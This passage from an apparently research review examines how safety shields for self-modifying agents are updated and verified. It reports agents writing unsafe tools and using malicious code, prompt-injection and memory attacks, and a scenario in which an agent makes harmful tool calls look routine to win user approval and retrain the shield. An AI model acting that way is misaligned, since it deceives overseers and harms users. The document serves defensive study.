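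Shao and colleagues tested new basic actions by giving agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one that unpacks archives. The second needed more care, for example because an archive might contain unsafe file paths. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, and the worst model in 76%. In about half of these cases the tool itself was faulty, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. These rates are rough because the test had only 25 pairs and used another language model as the judge.

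Agents were also poor at vetting external tools. When the researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, the best of six models refused in only 7.3% of cases to turn them into tools. An explicit instruction to assess safety beforehand raised this to 69%. None of the tests covered agents that create other agents during a run, so they provide little evidence about new actors.

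These results do not contradict the proof that an absolute shield covers every new strategy, because the experiments mostly measured whether the agent would refuse or recognise something harmful, not whether it could get past a shield. But a shield covers only the harms its rules describe, and developers may rely on the model's refusals for the rest. Changes the agent makes to itself can weaken those refusals while the shield stays the same. They could also weaken AgentSpec's option of asking a language model to reconsider, if that same model has changed.

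Unintended actions also occur outside such experiments. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

Blocking a harmful action does not remove the memory or skill that led the agent to propose it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen and colleagues' October 2026 survey of 683 papers, found that most work concerns what an agent stores, retrieves and does, and how to contain a failure where it appears. The survey found little evidence on whether repairing a memory or skill also corrects others derived from it, or whether the agent remains safe once it starts adapting again. A shield that stops the customer-service agent's refunds could therefore score perfectly on a test of blocked actions while the agent keeps building new strategies on the same mistaken lesson.

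## Can a shield be updated as fast as the agent changes?

A fixed shield becomes outdated when the agent gains a tool, the environment changes or a new kind of harm appears. Updating it involves noticing the change, deciding what the shield should now block, then building and deploying the new version. A computer can do some of these steps in seconds, but others need data or human judgement and take much longer.

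### The cost of a delay

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent writes five new tools a day, 2% of them are harmful in a way that no rule covers, and each review takes ten days. By Little's law, a standard result about queues, the average number of tools under review equals the number written per day multiplied by the days each review takes, or 5 × 10 = 50. On average, one of these is harmful and 49 are harmless. Default allow leaves the harmful tool in use during review, while default deny blocks it along with the 49 harmless ones.

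A quick automatic check could reduce both numbers. Suppose it releases 80% of new tools at once, including a quarter of the harmful ones, and engineers still review every tool within ten days. (These figures are also illustrative.)

| Policy | Uncovered harmful tools in use | Tools the agent cannot use yet |
|---|---|---|
| Default allow | 1 | 0 |
| Default deny | 0 | 50 |
| Automatic check, then review | 0.25 | 10 |

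The estimate assumes that reviewers catch every harmful tool and keep up with the agent. If they can finish only four tools a day, the backlog grows by one tool a day without limit. If the agent writes 500 tools a day and each review still takes ten days, default allow leaves 100 harmful tools in use and default deny leaves 5,000 tools waiting.

### Recomputing the shield from a better model

The most direct update keeps the rule and recomputes the table of allowed actions from a better model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this while the agent learns. A single procedure estimates the probability of each outcome from the agent's experience, then updates both the shield and the agent's strategy. The method assumes that the environment does not change and that engineers know every state and transition. It therefore suits a tool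 whose possible outcomes engineers have listed but whose risks nobody has measured.

Dynamic shields need less prior knowledge. They use automata learning, which infers a state machine from recorded runs, to build an approximate safety model during training. Heck and colleagues note that their shields could make such methods provably safe, but only if someone can guarantee the accuracy of the learned model. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues provide one such guarantee with their probability ranges. Their proof also covers models that merge many real states into one, and shows that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action.

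Collecting the data can take much longer than the computation. After a thousand uses without an accident, the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval still includes accident risks of up to about 0.37% per use. An agent that uses a new tool 20 times a day would need 50 days to collect that evidence, and any of those uses could cause an accident.

The computation can also be slow, especially when the agent cannot observe its exact state. The shield must then track the set of states the agent might be in, and a model with *n* states has 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 such sets. A grid of 64 cells has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into parts and computes a local shield for each. Every part also includes the states just across its border, so its shield can check what happens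 when the agent leaves. Four parts of 16 cells have about 260,000 sets in total, ignoring the border cells. Computers can work on the parts in parallel, and the method kept agents safe in environments about a hundred times larger than other model-based methods could handle.

Carr and colleagues use a fixed set of actions, but dividing the model could also make updates faster. If a new tool works in only one part, engineers may need to recompute only that part's shield. If a change shrinks the part's winning region, as a new environment move can, neighbouring shields may still permit moves into states that are no longer safe. Those shields would then need updating too, and the updates may spread from part to part through the whole model.

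### Repairing a rule that has become impossible

Sometimes a better model shows that no shield can enforce the rule any longer. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) handles this by changing the rule. GR(1) is a fragment of LTL for rules of the form "if the environment keeps to these assumptions, the agent will keep to these guarantees". Synthesis for such rules takes polynomial time, whereas for full LTL it can take doubly exponential time.

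Their main example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. X means "at the next step", and the guarantees are

G (highwater → X pump)

G (methane → X ¬pump)

because running the pump in methane could cause an explosion. The agent can keep both guarantees only if high water and methane never occur together, which is one of the assumptions.

During the run, a checker compares events with the assumptions. When it detects a violation, the system pauses the agent and starts the repair:

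1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has just happened.
2. A synthesis tool tests whether a shield can still enforce the old guarantees.
3. If no such shield exists, the tool produces a strategy with which the environment could defeat any shield, and the learning program uses this strategy to weaken the guarantees.

In the mine, the repair changes the flooding rule to

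G ((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump)

Georgescu and colleagues prove that a shield can enforce the repaired rule and that the agent can continue from its current state.

The agents trained while the assumption held and were then tested in a mine where it could fail. The table gives averages over ten runs for the learning agents. The rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Obeyed the rule in training | Obeyed it in the test | Reward in the test |
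|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent with a self-repairing shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rule | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learning agent trained to limit violations, without a shield (CPO) | 100% | 1% | −780 |

These percentages measure compliance with the repaired rule, so the mine can still flood at a score of 100%. If the methane never clears, the shield will let the water rise indefinitely. When the researchers added a requirement that high water always clears eventually, no shield could enforce it until they also assumed that the mine would repeatedly be free of methane for two steps.

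A second experiment used the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine's oxygen began to run out twice as fast as modelled. The repair kept the rule that oxygen must never reach zero and dropped some requirements to reach divers. The repaired shield succeeded in every test, while a shield built from the old oxygen model succeeded in none.

Both tests changed the environment but not the agent's actions. The method is also poorly suited to harmful new tools. Its proof requires the new guarantees to permit everything the old ones permitted, so a repair can remove an impossible demand but cannot ban a harm that the old rule missed. The pause for repairs is another limitation, because the mine continues to fill while the software searches. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that this search can become slow for large rules or frequent repairs.

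### Learning from harm

A shield can add its own bans after an accident. The shield in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) starts with an empty table. Whenever an action causes a catastrophe, the shield records the action and the state and blocks that pair from then on. Several agents can share one table. Suppose a fleet has 100 cars and there are 50 possible catastrophic pairs. If every car receives each new entry before it can repeat the mistake, the fleet has at most 50 catastrophes in total, instead of up to 50 for each car.

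The table cannot prevent the first instance of any of these catastrophes. Shperberg and colleagues expect some dangerous events to be so rare that they will probably never recur, and for those, updating the shield afterwards is always too late. A new tool could also cause a separate first accident in every state, because the table does not generalise from one state to similar ones.

The method requires a discrete environment, a small number of catastrophic pairs, and an agent that can recognise a catastrophic action when it occurs. The last condition is hard to meet. Suppose a robot enters a corridor where every available action leads one step closer to a pit. Recording the last step does not help, because the robot had no safe action left once it made the mistake of entering the corridor.

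In a small test environment, the shielded learner ShieldPPO caused fewer catastrophes and earned more reward than ordinary learning and several safe-learning methods. Its advantage was greatest when several agents shared a table, or when one agent performed several tasks with the same catastrophic actions. The tests introduced new tasks but did not give the agents new tools.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning In Black-Box Environments Via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) presents ADVICE, a shield that generalises from past accidents. ADVICE leaves the agent unprotected for an initial period, typically 500 to 1,000 episodes, then trains a neural network to place safe examples close together and far from unsafe ones. When the agent proposes an action, the shield finds the most similar recorded examples and permits the action if at least K of them were safe. Otherwise,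 it looks for an alternative that passes the test, and permits the original action if there is none.

ADVICE also adjusts K to the agent's recent record. If a share μ of episodes over a long period ended in a violation, K rises when the recent share exceeds

μ + √(μ(1 − μ))

With μ at 10%, the shield becomes more cautious only after the recent share exceeds 40%, so it could respond slowly to a new danger. ADVICE reduced violations during training by about 50% compared with other methods. Like ActSafe and SOOPER, it represents every action as a fixed-length list of numbers, so an agent that gained a gripper would need a longer list and new examples, including accidents.

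### Restricting how the agent changes

Engineers can also restrict the agent's updates so that an outdated shield matters less. In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) certify a range of weights for the agent's neural network within which every version of the agent is safe on an old task. Designers first label every unsafe combination of state and action. The agent counts as safe if its most probable action is safe in every state that has an unsafe action.

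To check this, SafeAdapt adds up the probabilities of the safe actions in each such state. If there are *m* safe actions and their total probability exceeds m/(m + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(m + 1), while the unsafe actions together have less than 1/(m + 1). The most probable action is therefore safe. With three safe actions, for example, the total must exceed 75%.

The software then calculates a range for each weight so that this condition holds for every combination of weights within those ranges. The agent can learn a new task with any method that adjusts its weights step by step. After each step, the software moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest limit. The proof covers every version of the agent during this training, provided the agent always takes its most probable action.

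Anisimov and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a small grid world with holes in the ice, and moved the holes for the new task. The table gives averages over ten runs. EWC, an existing method, penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task.

| Training on the new task | Dangerous states handled safely on the old task | Safe runs on the old task | Success on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
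| No restriction | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On larger lakes, SafeAdapt kept the agent safe on the old task, but performance on the new task fell modestly at the largest size, eight by eight cells. The certified range may contain no good strategy for a new task.

An absolute shield already covers every strategy, so this certificate would be most useful when the shield is missing, for example while engineers replace it. But the certificate does not cover dangers that exist only in the new task. Both tasks also had the same actions. A new action would need an extra output in the neural network, and the old certificate does not guarantee that this output won't score highest in a dangerous state.

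### Updating rules for language-model agents

Four systems from 2026 automatically update the safeguards of language-model agents. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with rules that experts wrote for AgentSpec and revises them using runs that people labelled safe or unsafe. A false alarm suggests that a rule is too broad, and a missed danger that it is too narrow. A logic-learning program finds the properties that best distinguish the two kinds of error. AutoSpec then tries possible edits on the labelled runs and keeps the best one.

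In their example, a rule that flags every network call wrongly flags nine safe scripts that use a package manager, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses a script that reaches the network by another route and sends out stolen passwords. AutoSpec therefore adds a second condition, and the result is

(network_call ∧ ¬package_manager) ∨ (reads_credentials ∧ external_host)

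The exception removes the false alarms, but it could also let a malicious package through if no labelled run contains one.

The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of dangers caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The revised rules raised it from 0.70 to 0.98 for programming agents and from 0.49 to 0.93 for a simulated household robot. The robot result counts all 52 unsafe runs in the collection, so it probably includes runs that AutoSpec learned from. In a separate test on new tasks, they scored 0.96 and 0.84. Revising the rules took about 20 seconds for the programming agents and 12 for the robot, so collecting the labels probably takes far longer.

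*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HARD, a defence that learns from successful attacks. HARD updates both the security instructions that the agent's model reads and a filter on the actions that the model proposes. For each failed run, a language model decides which of the two to change, and a language model then rewrites it. GLM-5.2 did both jobs in the main experiments. The researchers tested HARD on four kinds of attack, including corrupted memories and instructions hidden in web pages. Without a defence, 21% to 66% of attacks succeeded, depending on the kind. With the updated defence, between 1% and about 15% succeeded, although the paper's text and table give different rates within that range. Against an attacker who kept adapting to the agent's responses, the success rate fell only from 36% to 27%.

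*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates written instructions, memories, skills and permissions after every task, using only what it has learned from earlier tasks. It also retrains a separate model that judges risk, but more slowly. The researchers measured the effect over a sequence of 1,024 tasks.

| Protection | Tasks with an unsafe outcome | Tasks completed |
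|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 23% |
| SafeCoEvo without updates | 28% | 44% |
| Written parts updated | 18% | 75% |
| Risk model retrained as well | 14% | 76% |

On 300 further tasks, with updates switched off, the trained system had unsafe outcomes in 8% and completed 81%.

*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* describes EVOLVE, a system that writes a program to detect each new kind of risk it finds, merges that program with similar ones from a growing library and has a language model audit the result. EVOLVE achieved F1 scores of about 0.86 to 0.92 at classifying recorded agent runs as safe or unsafe.

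None of these experiments follows an agent that gains tools during a run while its safeguards try to keep up.

| System | Feedback for updates | What was new in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | Human labels on whole runs | Runs and tasks, with the same tools |
| HARD | A language model's verdict on each run | Attacks, with the same tools |
| SafeCoEvo | The benchmark's own scores after each task | Tasks and, for security, whole scenarios with their own attack tools |
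| EVOLVE | Its own analysis and audit of each case | Risks, plus small trials with a robot arm and a software agent |

SafeCoEvo comes closest to a test with new tools, because each security task includes an attack tool from its own scenario and the final test used four unfamiliar scenarios. But the results do not separate the effect of unfamiliar tools from that of unfamiliar tasks. EVOLVE's trials with new equipment were small, with only three tasks for the robot arm. EVOLVE stopped the arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a cube onto a person, and it made the arm clear an obstacle before moving a knife.

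Ma and colleagues explain that AutoSpec can handle a new tool once someone adds properties that describe it. Until then, the rules cannot refer to anything specific to the tool, however many labelled runs AutoSpec receives.

### Changing shields in the middle of a task

An update can cause problems even if the new shield is correct. For example, the usual proof that a shielded agent learns the best available strategy requires the shield to stay fixed. Suppose the old shield replaces +1 with 0 when the small tank is at level 3, and the new one replaces +1 with −1. Proposing +1 now has a different result, so the agent's estimate of that proposal's value is out of date. The proof applies once the updates stop, but that may never happen if the shield changes with every new tool. The agent may still learn well in practice.

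A new shield can take over safely only if the system is already in that shield's winning region. Suppose the inflow is 0 or 1, and engineers replace the overflow rule with a stricter one that keeps the tank at level 3 or below. The new winning region is 0 to 3, so if the tank is at level 4 when they switch, the new rule is already broken. They could leave the old shield in control until the level falls, but if one unit flows in at every step, even constant draining keeps the tank at level 4, and they may never be able to switch safely.

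Engineers can therefore switch safely only when the current state is in the new shield's winning region. To guarantee that they can eventually switch, they have to solve another game, in which the agent must reach that region while still obeying the old rule.

*Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (2021) treats the replacement of a drone's controller during a mission as a synthesis problem of this kind. Engineers specify a transition requirement, which is a safety rule for the switch itself. The standard one is

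G (¬OldStopped ∨ NewStarted)

The old controller keeps running until the new one has started, so the drone is never without control. Engineers could add requirements, such as finishing a landing before the switch. The new controller must also never get stuck or try to block events it cannot control.

The solution includes a function that sets the new controller's starting state from the old one's current state. A new shield also needs the old one's state if its rule depends on past events. Suppose an agent has read a private file, so the old shield blocks all external messages. If the new shield starts with no record of that, it will let the agent send the file's contents. Copying the old state prevents this only if the old shield recorded everything the new rule depends on. Otherwise, the new shield must block external messages until someone establishes what the agent has read.

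### Who checks the updater?

Anyone who controls a shield's updates can change what it permits, even without access to its code. Ma and colleagues suggest collecting labels for AutoSpec from users who approve or reject the agent's borderline tool calls. An agent that learned to make harmful calls look routine could then get users to approve them, which would teach AutoSpec to permit them. AutoSpec's tests do not measure this risk because they used runs that people had labelled for the study.

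Updates made in good faith can also introduce faults. On average, over 20% of the checking programs that EVOLVE first wrote with two of its models contained security vulnerabilities, and in one domain half of them did. The audit reduced the rate from 45% to 8% for one model's programming tasks and from 16% to 2% for another model's finance tasks. But the auditor and the writer are the same language model with different instructions, so the auditor may miss the writer's mistakes. A language model also counted the vulnerabilities, and it could have missed some of the same ones.

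HARD's results show the opposite fault, an update that blocks too much. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the defences, the success rate of attacks through corrupted memory fell from 64% to 20%, but the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed while under attack also fell, from 58% to 7%. When Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote them, the attack success rate fell to 8% and the agent completed 85% of those tasks. An organisation that counted only blocked attacks would miss this difference in completed tasks.

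Formal methods can do part of the check without a language model. In Georgescu and colleagues' system, a synthesis tool tests whether a shield can enforce each repaired rule. Passing this test does not show that the rule is good. In the mine, the agent could also have satisfied a repaired rule that gave up protection against explosions but kept protection against floods. Someone has to decide beforehand which guarantees the software may weaken.

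As a safeguard, software could tighten a shield automatically, but a person would have to approve any update that permits more actions. Removing actions from an absolute shield's table cannot make the remaining ones lead straight to harm, but it can leave a state with no permitted action. Engineers therefore have to recompute the winning region before they use the stricter table.

A person can review an update properly only if it is readable. In a study by Ma and colleagues, ten practitioners rated AutoSpec's rules 4.8 out of 5 for how easy they were to modify, compared with 2.7 for a language model that classified runs directly. Readable rules should shorten the review, but every new tool that needs a person's approval still has to wait for it.
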